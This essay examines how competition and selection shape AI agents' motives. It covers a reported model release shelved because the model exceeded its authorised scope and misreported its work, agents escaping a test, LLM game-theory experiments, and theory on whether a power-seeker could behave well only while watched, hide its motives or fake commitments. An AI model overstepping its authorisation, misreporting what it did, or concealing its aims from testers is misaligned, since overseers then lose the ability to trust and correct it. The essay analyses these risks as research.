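Harris's remedy is to replace human judgement with objective tests, which seems sensible where a good test exists. Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the test. Some important qualities are also hard to measure objectively. For instance, whether an agent stayed within its instructions can depend on what a reasonable person would have taken them to allow.

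Even a good measure might not be enough if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. Harris proves that almost all programs will end up close to the maximum fitness under his conditions, but a few may not.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this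 was unsafe.

Overstepping made this version of GPT-6.1 Astra much less fit, because a release would have put a great many copies to work for customers. As in domestication, people decided what to keep, and they rejected a model that was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. That is evidence against the idea that competition always forces companies to release whatever performs best. But this was only one decision, and OpenAI made it under unusual scrutiny, after its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

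The decision selected against versions that overstep or misreport in ways OpenAI's tests can detect. It didn't depend on why the model behaved as it did. One plausible explanation for the behavior is persistence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. It also says Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult. An AI that has learned to push through obstacles may treat the need for permission as another obstacle.

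This explanation doesn't require any interest in power, and it fits the fact that persistence and overstepping increased together. But an AI that wanted reward, or more access for later use, might also overstep to finish the job. The published findings don't distinguish between these motives.

Tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, never did. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

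Both results could be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. A perfect score is also little evidence about rare behaviour. A model that oversteps in 3% of trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent trials without doing so.

After rejecting one version, OpenAI kept working on the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI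 improved on the version it shelved.

A developer could learn more about a model's motive by offering it extra access that wouldn't help with its task. Taking the access would suggest that the model wanted it for its own sake and wasn't merely persistent. But this test would work only if the model didn't recognise it, since a power-seeking model might deliberately behave well while someone was watching.

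## What happens when AI agents compete?

OpenAI tested one model at a time, but AI agents increasingly deal with each other, for example when they negotiate for different firms. Other agents then become part of the selecting environment. Researchers have begun to study this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play simple games and then working out which behaviour would spread.

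### Aggression on request

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in an experiment that others have since copied. They asked a model to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English. A model then turned these into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of an error that reversed the program's choice.

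Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of 12 players. Each player has one of the three attitudes and draws a program with that attitude at random for every match. The population changes through a Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958:

1. Every player plays every other player, and its total score is its fitness.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
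3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, whatever that player's score.
4. These steps repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that dies out never returns, so one of the three always takes over eventually, even if all are equally fit. If they are equally fit, each of the 12 original players is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. An attitude's chance of taking over therefore equals its starting share, which is 33% for four of the 12 players and 67% for eight. If aggressive players start with a two-thirds share and take over in 60% of runs, aggression has done slightly worse than chance.

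Frequency dependence makes the starting mix matter in another way. With strategies by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and no errors, the average points per round were:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

With four players of each kind, an aggressive player's scores against its 11 opponents total 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8, and a cooperative player's total 27.2. With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, both totals are 21.4. With ten aggressive players and one of each other kind, an aggressive player's total is higher than a cooperative player's, at 20.6 to 18.5. The simulations fit this arithmetic. Aggression took over in only 14% of runs that began with equal shares. It took over in 66% of runs that began with eight aggressive players, which is almost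 exactly the rate expected from luck.

### Newer models, errors and second drafts

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. With the default prompt, which describes the game directly, aggressive strategies took over in these shares of runs:

| | Equal shares, no errors | Equal shares, 10% errors | Two thirds aggressive, no errors | Two thirds aggressive, 10% errors |
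|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from luck | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without errors, aggression did much worse than it would have by chance alone. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies hardly ever cooperated, so they earned about 1.02 points per round from each other. They earned only 1.08 from cooperative strategies, because those retaliated. Cooperative strategies earned 1.07 from aggressive ones and 3.00 from each other, so even a single cooperative player among 11 aggressive ones would earn slightly more than they did. Aggression still took over in 22% of runs when it started with two thirds of the population, because chance has a large effect among only 12 players.

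Errors helped aggression with every model and prompt when the attitudes started out equally common. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because errors disguise aggression, which gives victims less reason to retaliate. Errors also reduce what cooperators gain from each other. In the 2025 study, cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies scored 2.99 against each other without errors and 2.07 with them, while aggressive strategies earned about the same either way.

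Even so, the takeover rates of 52–63% in the last column don't show that aggression was fitter. With no advantage either way, the rate would be about 67%, and over 500 runs luck would seldom move it by more than about four points. A rate of 63% is therefore consistent with no advantage, and 52% is a clear disadvantage. The strongest result for aggression came from a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 77% of runs with errors and an aggressive majority. Even without errors, its cooperative strategies earned 0.99 from aggressive opponents, less than the 1.29 that aggressive strategies earned from each other.

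A third prompt told the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. Zúñiga Bolívar compared attitudes by dividing the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones. Self-revision raised this ratio for all four models:

| | Payoff ratio, default | Payoff ratio, revised | Takeovers, default | Takeovers, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 12% | 59% |
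| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.82 | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.93 | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.45 | 0.58 | 22% | 28% |

The takeover figures are for populations that started two thirds aggressive and made no errors. Both studies warn that asking models to improve their strategies could make aggression more viable. That worry is reasonable, but the improved strategies were also less aggressive, so self-revision mostly helped a mild, selective kind of aggression. The difference in cooperation rates between Claude's cooperative and aggressive strategies fell from 56 percentage points to 16. Its revised aggressive strategies earned 2.43 from each other instead of 1.00, which required a good deal of cooperation. They still narrowly beat cooperative opponents, 2.82 to 2.77.

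These experiments test how well a model writes an aggressive strategy when someone asks for one. They don't show how aggressive the model would be otherwise. Selection also acted only on the three attitudes, while the models stayed the same. Each of the newer models turned its own strategies into code, so bad programming could look like weak aggression. Zúñiga Bolívar's paper is a preprint, and its first version used incomplete sets of strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but correcting them didn't change the main conclusions. *Not a Monolith* (2026) uses the same design with models from four Chinese companies and also reports differences between companies.

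### Other rules, other winners

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let the models choose each move themselves and told them only to maximise their score. Most of their tournaments had 24 players, with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, so a strategy that scored 20% above average grew by about 44%.

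They also set the chance that a match would end after each round at 10%, 25% or 75%. At 75%, matches average only 1.3 rounds, fewer than the two that tit-for-tat needs to keep out unconditional defectors.

Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call catastrophic in hostile environments. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated the OpenAI model and every other rival but one. But the language models survived in the other tournaments, so a cooperative style was usually good enough. There were only seven tournaments, each with its own settings, so luck may have affected individual results.

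In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that changing the game could change which type of agent prospered. The agents, all copies of the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs that could read each other's code. Some had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

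Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate how each type's share would change if types with above-average payoffs grew and the others shrank. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff-maximisers replaced all the cooperative and deceptive agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

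They suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to program, whereas the Coin Game also requires planning movements around the grid. If so, the cooperative agents lost in the Coin Game partly because protecting themselves was technically difficult. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game, despite instructions to mislead them. All the games had two players, so agents couldn't form coalitions.

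### Small groups and small populations

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI agent that had either "collective" or "selfish" instructions. Users compared payoffs and tended to copy the model and instructions of someone more successful. The agents played three games in groups of four or 64. In the public goods game, each player either keeps a point or puts it into a pot. The pot is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 of their own point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The collective-risk game requires at least half the group to contribute, and the shared-resource game lets players exhaust a stock that would otherwise regrow.

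After 2,000 generations, the results were:

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%). Selfish instructions dominated the large groups in all three games, and everyone did badly as a result. Small groups helped collective agents just as they helped the prudent members in the earlier example of grabbers. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of collective agents, and others copy their success.

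This is good evidence that selfishness can spread among AI agents when people copy whatever earns most. But the simulation left out nearly everything that restrained bullies elsewhere. The agents couldn't talk or leave, and they couldn't find out who had defected because they saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a different version of the collective-risk game with five commercial models. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and destroys everything the players have kept. When p is above one half, the group does best by contributing exactly 120 units, or 20 each.

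Suppose p is 0.9 and one player gives 18 units instead of 20. The pool misses its target, so the five fair players average 2 units each and the shirker averages 2.2. As long as the catastrophe isn't certain, a player who gives less than the others in the group always earns more than they do on average. If those six players are the whole population, selection favours the shirker. But in a population of 30 that forms random groups, a fair player is grouped with the shirker only 5 times in 29 and averages 16.9 units, while the shirker still averages 2.2.

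Huynh and colleagues found the same reversal when they used the models' actual payoffs. Selection favoured the model that contributed least when the population was a single group of six. In larger, mixed populations, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share if the risk was moderate or high.

This is consistent with the result with 512 users, where smaller groups were better for cooperation, because the two studies varied different things. Willis and colleagues changed the size of the groups within a large population, while Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six and changed the size of the population. Cooperation did best with many small groups, which let successful groups out-produce the rest.

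The models were also less calculating than simple theories assume. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lower their own payoff. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most of them. When their partners' fixed behaviour made every contribution a loss, all five still contributed at least some of the time.

### Are newer models more selfish?

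Zúñiga Bolívar cites the 512-user study as finding that newer models worsen outcomes for society. However, the main results in the version that Willis and colleagues presented at a workshop in May 2026 don't establish such a trend, because they compare three recent models with each other rather than with older ones.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a much broader comparison, tested 25 models on 38 games and found mixed trends in cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-round versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size may explain some of the fall. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose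 from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can also behave differently. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso's measurements of behaviour don't show which models would spread, because a model that cooperates 70% of the time might prosper among reciprocators and lose badly to defectors.

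Even these cooperation rates may not be stable. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation still changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect also depended on the language of the prompt. When every payoff was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". So a prompt for selfishness may not produce selfish behaviour. Both studies led by Willis checked this and found that the aggressive or selfish strategies did cooperate less overall.

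### Selecting the agents themselves

Vallinder and Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had agents play a donation game over ten generations. The better-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. But these changes might not come from selection, because a model may tend to rewrite strategies in a particular direction regardless of which ones succeed.

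*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by adding a comparison without selection. In the paper's experiment, 20 agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable agents.

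In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that they wrote. In the comparison, two agents chosen at random left each round. The averages over ten runs of each were:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
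|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rise in accuracy without selection was not statistically significant, but rewording the prompts may have improved accuracy by itself. That could explain part of the rise to 94%, but it makes the fall to 10% more striking, because rewording would have pushed accuracy up. None of the agents knew how the market paid, received any feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so they couldn't have planned these changes.

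The second market paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so it didn't reward inaccuracy itself. Accuracy collapsed because working through a calculation takes more tokens than guessing. A market that pays for finished work could spread a habit of taking unauthorised access in the same way, if agents that finish more work also tend to have that habit. Persistence and overstepping seem to have occurred together like this in GPT-6.1 Astra. The experiment didn't test this possibility, and arithmetic gives an agent no opportunity to seek power.

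*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a survival simulation in which agents could attack each other but received no instructions about how to behave. When they had to compete to survive under moderate pressure, attacks made up 9–14% of their actions. When all of them survived but only some reproduced, the attacks stopped, perhaps because the other agents were now potential mates.

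## Can a calculating power-seeker simply behave well wherever that pays?

A hawk fights even when it will probably get hurt, and an unconditional defector keeps defecting long after its partners have stopped cooperating. A cleverer power-seeker could avoid both mistakes. It could give way in a population of hawks, share its meat in a forager band, and stay within its instructions while a developer was watching, then take more whenever it was safe. If it can copy the fittest behaviour in each environment, it is hard to see how anything could outcompete it.

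### An agent that selection can't remove

This argument came up on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. One participant worried that competition between AI systems would wear away any small concern they had for humans. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt replied by asking whether selection would eventually favour only agents that mostly care about long-run power. Such an agent can do whatever secures that power, so it should be able to compete with any other.

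He was defending the idea that a little kindness could survive. An agent that cares mostly about power and slightly about humans can compete almost as hard as one that cares only about power. Suppose it spends a millionth of its resources on humans in every generation and grows more slowly by the same fraction. It would take about 700,000 generations for its numbers to halve relative to those of the pure power-seekers. If it spent 2%, that would take 34 generations. If it delayed its kindness until the competition was over, it would lose nothing.

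He made an exception for extreme competition between agents that can't coordinate. If a race for energy heated the planet until the oceans boiled, keeping humans alive might require enormous shelters. An AI that cared about humans only one part in a million couldn't spare the resources to build them, and it couldn't put off helping until later. He was optimistic that the agents would coordinate before that happened.

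Another user objected that humans evolved too, and don't mostly care about long-run power. ryan_greenblatt clarified that he had only meant that selection won't remove systems that care about long-run power. He had no strong view on whether other systems would persist, especially in earlier periods such as human evolution. If selection continued forever, he would expect every surviving system to act as if it were pursuing long-run power, but other motives could explain the same behaviour.

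The clarified claim is much weaker than the claim that power-seeking always wins, because an agent can avoid elimination by tying with its competitors. But a trait that ties almost everywhere and wins somewhere is still fitter overall. A clerk who steals only when the camera is broken, for example, does as well as an honest clerk while the camera works and better once it breaks. Rebutting this argument requires showing that the calculating agent sometimes does worse.

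### The price of good judgement

The user who objected thought that long-run power is no use to an agent that doesn't survive the short run, and that surviving can require different things from gaining power. He gave the admittedly rough example of people who gain power by rising to the top of a tribe, often by not being nice. But tribes exist because people like each other's company, and they do so because most people are nice. Seeking power inside a tribe therefore works only because there was strong selection for niceness first.

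ryan_greenblatt answered that a system which cared about long-run power could see all this and look after its short-term survival as a means to an end. That seems right as far as it goes. A starving farmer who dreams of founding an empire will eat his seed corn just as readily as one who only wants to live until spring. Wanting power in forty years doesn't stop anyone from noticing that he needs to eat today.

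It does require him to judge correctly when to hold back, though. Take the clerk who gains 2 from an unnoticed theft and loses 18 if someone catches him. Suppose that half of his opportunities carry a 2% chance of being caught and the other half a 38% chance. A theft of the first kind is worth 1.6 on average and a theft of the second kind costs him 5.6. The clerks then do as follows, per opportunity:

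| Clerk | Average result |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0 |
| Steals every time | −2 |
| Steals only when it is safe, and always judges correctly | +0.8 |
| Same, but misjudges one opportunity in ten | +0.44 |
| Same, but misjudges three in ten | −0.28 |

The calculating thief does better than the honest clerk as long as he misjudges fewer than 22% of his opportunities. If the time and worry of working out the risks also lower his payoff by 0.3 each time, the limit falls to 14%. If the shop fixes its cameras so that no opportunity is safe, a thief who realises this steals nothing but still loses the 0.3 in working it out, so he does worse than the clerk who never considers stealing.

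Fit values and strategic skill can therefore substitute for each other. In a well-run shop, the honest clerk keeps his job without any strategic skill because his values happen to suit the shop, while a skilled thief can keep his even though his values suit it badly. Only an unskilled thief is sure to lose his job. Selection acts strongly on what agents want while they are short-sighted and inconsistent, as people are. Once they all plan well, selection has less effect on what they want, because they would behave in much the same way whatever they wanted.

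That partly protects capable AI systems from selection against their motives, whether those motives are kind or ruthless. The sooner good planners appear, the fewer generations there are in which selection can remove either kind.

### When others know what you want

The shop in this example punishes theft and ignores what its clerks want. But people often respond to motives. They are careful around someone they know to be greedy, and work harder for a partner who they think cares about their interests. Economists have studied how this affects the evolution of preferences. In their models, each player acts rationally to get what it wants, but its fitness depends on its material payoff, which may differ from what it wants.

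Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable*, used such a model to compare the success of altruistic and selfish players. In the version that later authors use, two players choose how much effort to make. If the first chooses x and the second chooses y, the first player's material payoff is

x(1 + ky − x)

and the second player's is y(1 + kx − y). The number k measures how much one player's effort helps or harms the other. It is positive for two people building a house together, since each one's work makes the other's more useful. It is negative for two boats fishing in one lake, since each takes fish that the other could have caught.

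Each player tries to maximise its own payoff plus some multiple of the other player's. The multiple is positive for an altruist, negative for a spiteful player and zero for a selfish one. If the payoff is control over resources, the selfish player is also a pure power-seeker. It also calculates well, because it always makes the best reply to what it expects the other player to do.

To find the first player's choice, take the derivative of x(1 + ky − x) + a·y(1 + kx − y) with respect to x and set it to zero. This gives

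x = (1 + k(1 + a)y)/2

and the second player, whose weight on the other's payoff is b, follows the same rule with x and y exchanged and b in place of a. Solving the two equations together gives

x = (2 + k(1 + a))/(4 − k²(1 + a)(1 + b)).

With k = 0.5, two selfish players each choose an effort of 0.667 and earn 0.444. If one altruist with a = 1/3 enters the selfish population, it chooses an effort of 0.727. Its selfish partner, who knows what the altruist wants, raises its effort to 0.682. The altruist earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 that selfish players earn with each other.

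If its partner's effort stayed at 0.667, working harder than is selfishly best would lower the altruist's payoff by 0.004, to 0.441. But the partner also works harder, which raises the altruist's payoff by 0.006, for a net gain of 0.002. The partner does this out of self-interest, because a selfish player's best effort is higher when the other player works harder, and it knows the altruist will.

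In this setting, a selfish power-seeker can't get the same benefit by copying the altruist and working at 0.727. Its partner knows that it is selfish and expects it to work at 0.667, so the partner doesn't work any harder, and the power-seeker loses the 0.004.

With k = −0.5, the same reasoning favours spite. A player with a = −0.2 fishes a little more than is selfishly best, its selfish rival expects this and fishes less, and the spiteful player comes out ahead, with 0.161 instead of 0.160. The table compares the selfish players with the altruists (when k = 0.5) and the spiteful players (when k = −0.5):

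| Player's payoff | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with a selfish partner | 0.4444 | 0.1600 |
| Altruist or spiteful player, with a selfish partner | 0.4463 | 0.1607 |
| Selfish, with an altruist or spiteful partner | 0.4649 | 0.1558 |
| Altruist or spiteful player, with its own kind | 0.4688 | 0.1563 |

In both columns, the second figure is higher than the first, so the newcomers can invade a selfish population. The fourth is higher than the third, so a selfish player can't invade once the newcomers have taken over. When k = 0.5, altruists earn less than their selfish partners in every match with them, but still spread because selfish players mostly play each other. When k = −0.5, spiteful players take over, and everyone then earns less than the selfish players did.

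Alex Possajennikov derived the general result in 2000, and DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton give it in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. The stable weight is a = k/(2 − k), or 1/3 when k is 0.5 and −0.2 when k is −0.5. More altruism than this would not be stable. If k is 0.5 and everyone has a weight of 1, each player earns 0.5, the most that both can get, but a selfish newcomer would earn 0.51 against them.

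The advantage is small. An entrant that earns 0.446 in a population averaging 0.444 would need roughly 170 generations to double its share, and in a small population, chance could easily eliminate it first. But *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game of this kind, and for almost every type of bias, some amount of the bias benefits the player who has it. The bias might be altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. So under any process in which higher payoffs lead to more copies, the population doesn't converge on players who maximise only their own payoffs.

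Their explanation is the one in the example. Near the best choice, a small deviation lowers the payoff very little, because payoffs are almost flat there. In the example with k = 0.5, halving the altruist's extra effort would cut the direct loss to a quarter but the gain from the partner's response only to about half. For a small enough bias, the gain is therefore larger than the loss, provided the bias goes in the right direction. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* extends this work by following how the whole distribution of preferences changes over time, instead of only testing whether a population can resist invaders.

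The claim that a calculating agent can always do at least as well as any other is correct only when nobody responds to what it wants. An extra route never hurts a hiker alone on a mountain, but a negotiator can be worse off with an extra option if the other side knows she would take it. The theorem doesn't imply that kind agents do best, though, because the bias that helps an agent could just as easily be a nasty one.

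### Hidden motives

The results so far assume that each player knows what the other wants. If the altruist with a = 1/3 enters the selfish population and nobody can tell it from the rest, its partner's effort stays at 0.667 and the altruist earns 0.441, less than the selfish players' 0.444. A hidden selfish player can also exploit a population of these altruists, earning 0.473 while they earn 0.469 from each other. Selfish players therefore take over, and everyone eventually earns 0.444.

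*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) finds, in a very general model, that when nobody can observe preferences, caring only about one's own material payoff is stable in essentially any standard environment, as long as the society divides into many subgroups. That condition resembles the finding that extortion does well only in tiny populations, where a player's partner is also one of its few rivals. With many subgroups, lowering a partner's payoff does little to improve a player's standing in the whole society.

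This is the best support in economic theory for the calculating power-seeker. If it can keep its motive secret, others can respond only to its actions, which it can choose.

But most motives are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. Suppose that selfish players recognise the altruist with probability q and otherwise take it for one of themselves, and that the altruist knows whether it has been recognised. An altruist with a weight of 1/3 then gains only if q is above 63%. With a weight of 0.05, the threshold is only about 9%, because such a small bias lowers the altruist's payoff very little when nobody notices it. Partial visibility can therefore protect weak altruism where it wouldn't protect a stronger form. Heifetz and colleagues also analysed a case in which players observe each other's preferences with some error, and again the population didn't converge on pure payoff-maximisers.

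For a calculating power-seeker, fully revealing its motive once may matter more than constantly giving hints that tell others almost nothing. In a 2007 analysis that allowed every possible preference, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that selection can make a strict Nash equilibrium unstable if players sometimes see exactly what their opponents want, even if this happens very rarely. A strict Nash equilibrium is an outcome where any player who changes its choice alone does worse. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that all of these outcomes stay stable when the signal about an opponent's preferences tells a player almost nothing, however often it arrives.

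Selection doesn't always favour selfishness, even when motives are hidden. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) studied populations where preferences are private and similar individuals tend to meet. They found that the stable preference mixes selfishness with morality, which they define as doing what would be best if everyone else did the same.

The example with k = 0.5 shows how this can happen. Suppose that a few players always choose an effort of 0.75, and nobody can recognise them. They earn 0.469 from each other but only 0.4375 from selfish players, so they lose out if everyone meets at random. If they meet their own kind a quarter of the time, perhaps because children settle near their parents, they average 0.445 and spread. To spread, they need to meet their own kind in more than two matches out of nine.

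A power-seeker could join in this only if it wanted power for its kind and not just for itself. One that wanted power only for itself would slack when it met its own copy, since its partner's effort wouldn't depend on its own. A person can seek power without being selfish. ryan_greenblatt, for example, said he mostly cares about long-run power, at perhaps 98%, but he meant power for values like those he would hold after reflection, which he thought many other people probably share.

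### Can it fake or buy a conscience?

The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can be useful because they commit people to actions that wouldn't otherwise be in their interest. A shopkeeper with a furious temper will chase a thief for a mile over a loaf of bread. The bread isn't worth the chase, but thieves who know about his temper go elsewhere. Guilt can similarly support cooperation. If someone would feel terrible about cheating a partner, she won't do it even when she could get away with it, and people who can see this about her will choose her for work they can't check. As Heifetz and colleagues point out, the general idea that people can benefit from wanting something other than their own payoff goes back at least to Thomas Schelling.

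A calculating power-seeker has trouble here because it behaves well only when doing so benefits it. A partner who plans to leave the country for a year wants to know what it will do with the money when nobody is looking, and would not give it the job if they knew the true answer.

A calculating power-seeker could lie about its character, but how well that works depends on how much others must give up to detect the lie. Suppose strangers pair up for a single deal with the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma: 3 each if both are honest, 5 for a cheat and 0 for an honest victim, and 1 each if both cheat. An honest person can give up 0.6 to investigate people's characters and be sure of finding an honest partner, which leaves her with 2.4. If she doesn't investigate, she averages 3 times the honest share of the population, so investigating is worthwhile only if fewer than 80% of people are honest.

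When honest people make up less than 80% of the population, they investigate others and deal only with each other. Cheats are left with other cheats and earn 1, so honesty spreads. Above 80%, nobody investigates and cheating spreads, so the honest share settles at about 80%. If cheats become better actors, so that seeing through them takes 1.5 from an honest person's earnings, the share falls to 50%. If it takes more than 2, honest people earn less than cheats even when they find each other, and honesty disappears.

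Frank's case depends on feelings being hard to fake. That may be true of people, who blush and stammer, but a very capable agent might fake them well. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that treating preferences as known is a substantive assumption, and cite work by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin on why players would signal false preferences. They reply that players who deal with each other repeatedly can learn what their partners want. This helps less against an agent that hides its preferences in every interaction until an important one.

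An AI agent might be better at pretending than any human. But it is also easier to study in some ways, because a developer can test copies of it in thousands of different situations, which nobody can do with a business partner. Which of these matters more depends on whether the agent can tell when it is being tested, as some current models sometimes seem to.

The agent could also commit itself without having a conscience. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this undermines the original result about altruists. Suppose k = 0.5 and a selfish player can publicly bind itself to an effort of 0.714, for instance by signing a contract with a heavy penalty. Its selfish partner responds by working harder, and the committed player earns 0.4464, slightly more than the altruist's 0.4463. In a population of altruists with the stable weight of 1/3, the best effort it can commit to is 0.75, which is exactly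 what the altruists choose, and it earns the same as they do. Altruism is therefore no longer the only stable strategy.

Heifetz and colleagues mention that a player can also do this by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. For example, a ruthless landlord might employ a kindly manager and find that his tenants look after the flats. The landlord's motive is unchanged, but he gets this benefit only while he lets the manager be kind.

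An AI agent that can alter its own goals might give itself a real concern for its partners, because that would be the most convincing commitment it could make. If the change were permanent, the agent would have stopped being a pure power-seeker through its own calculation, without any selection. But a well-informed partner wouldn't trust the agent if it could reverse the change whenever it liked.

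Thinking also uses resources, whether the player is an altruist or an egoist, so DiGiovanni and colleagues penalized complicated strategies. With this penalty, the only stable strategy is a fixed habit when players face only one game. In the example with k = 0.5, the habit is to always choose an effort of 0.667. Calculating selfish players choose the same effort when they meet each other, but a player with the habit doesn't calculate or want anything, and it wins because its simpler strategy is penalized less.

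Players who face many different games would need a separate habit for each one. If each extra habit is enough of a burden, they do better to work out what to do from a single general preference. In numerical experiments, the population then converged on players who calculate and who also care about what others get, out of either altruism or spite. The games they faced determined which it was and how strong. A mix of cooperative and competitive games might leave them close to selfish.

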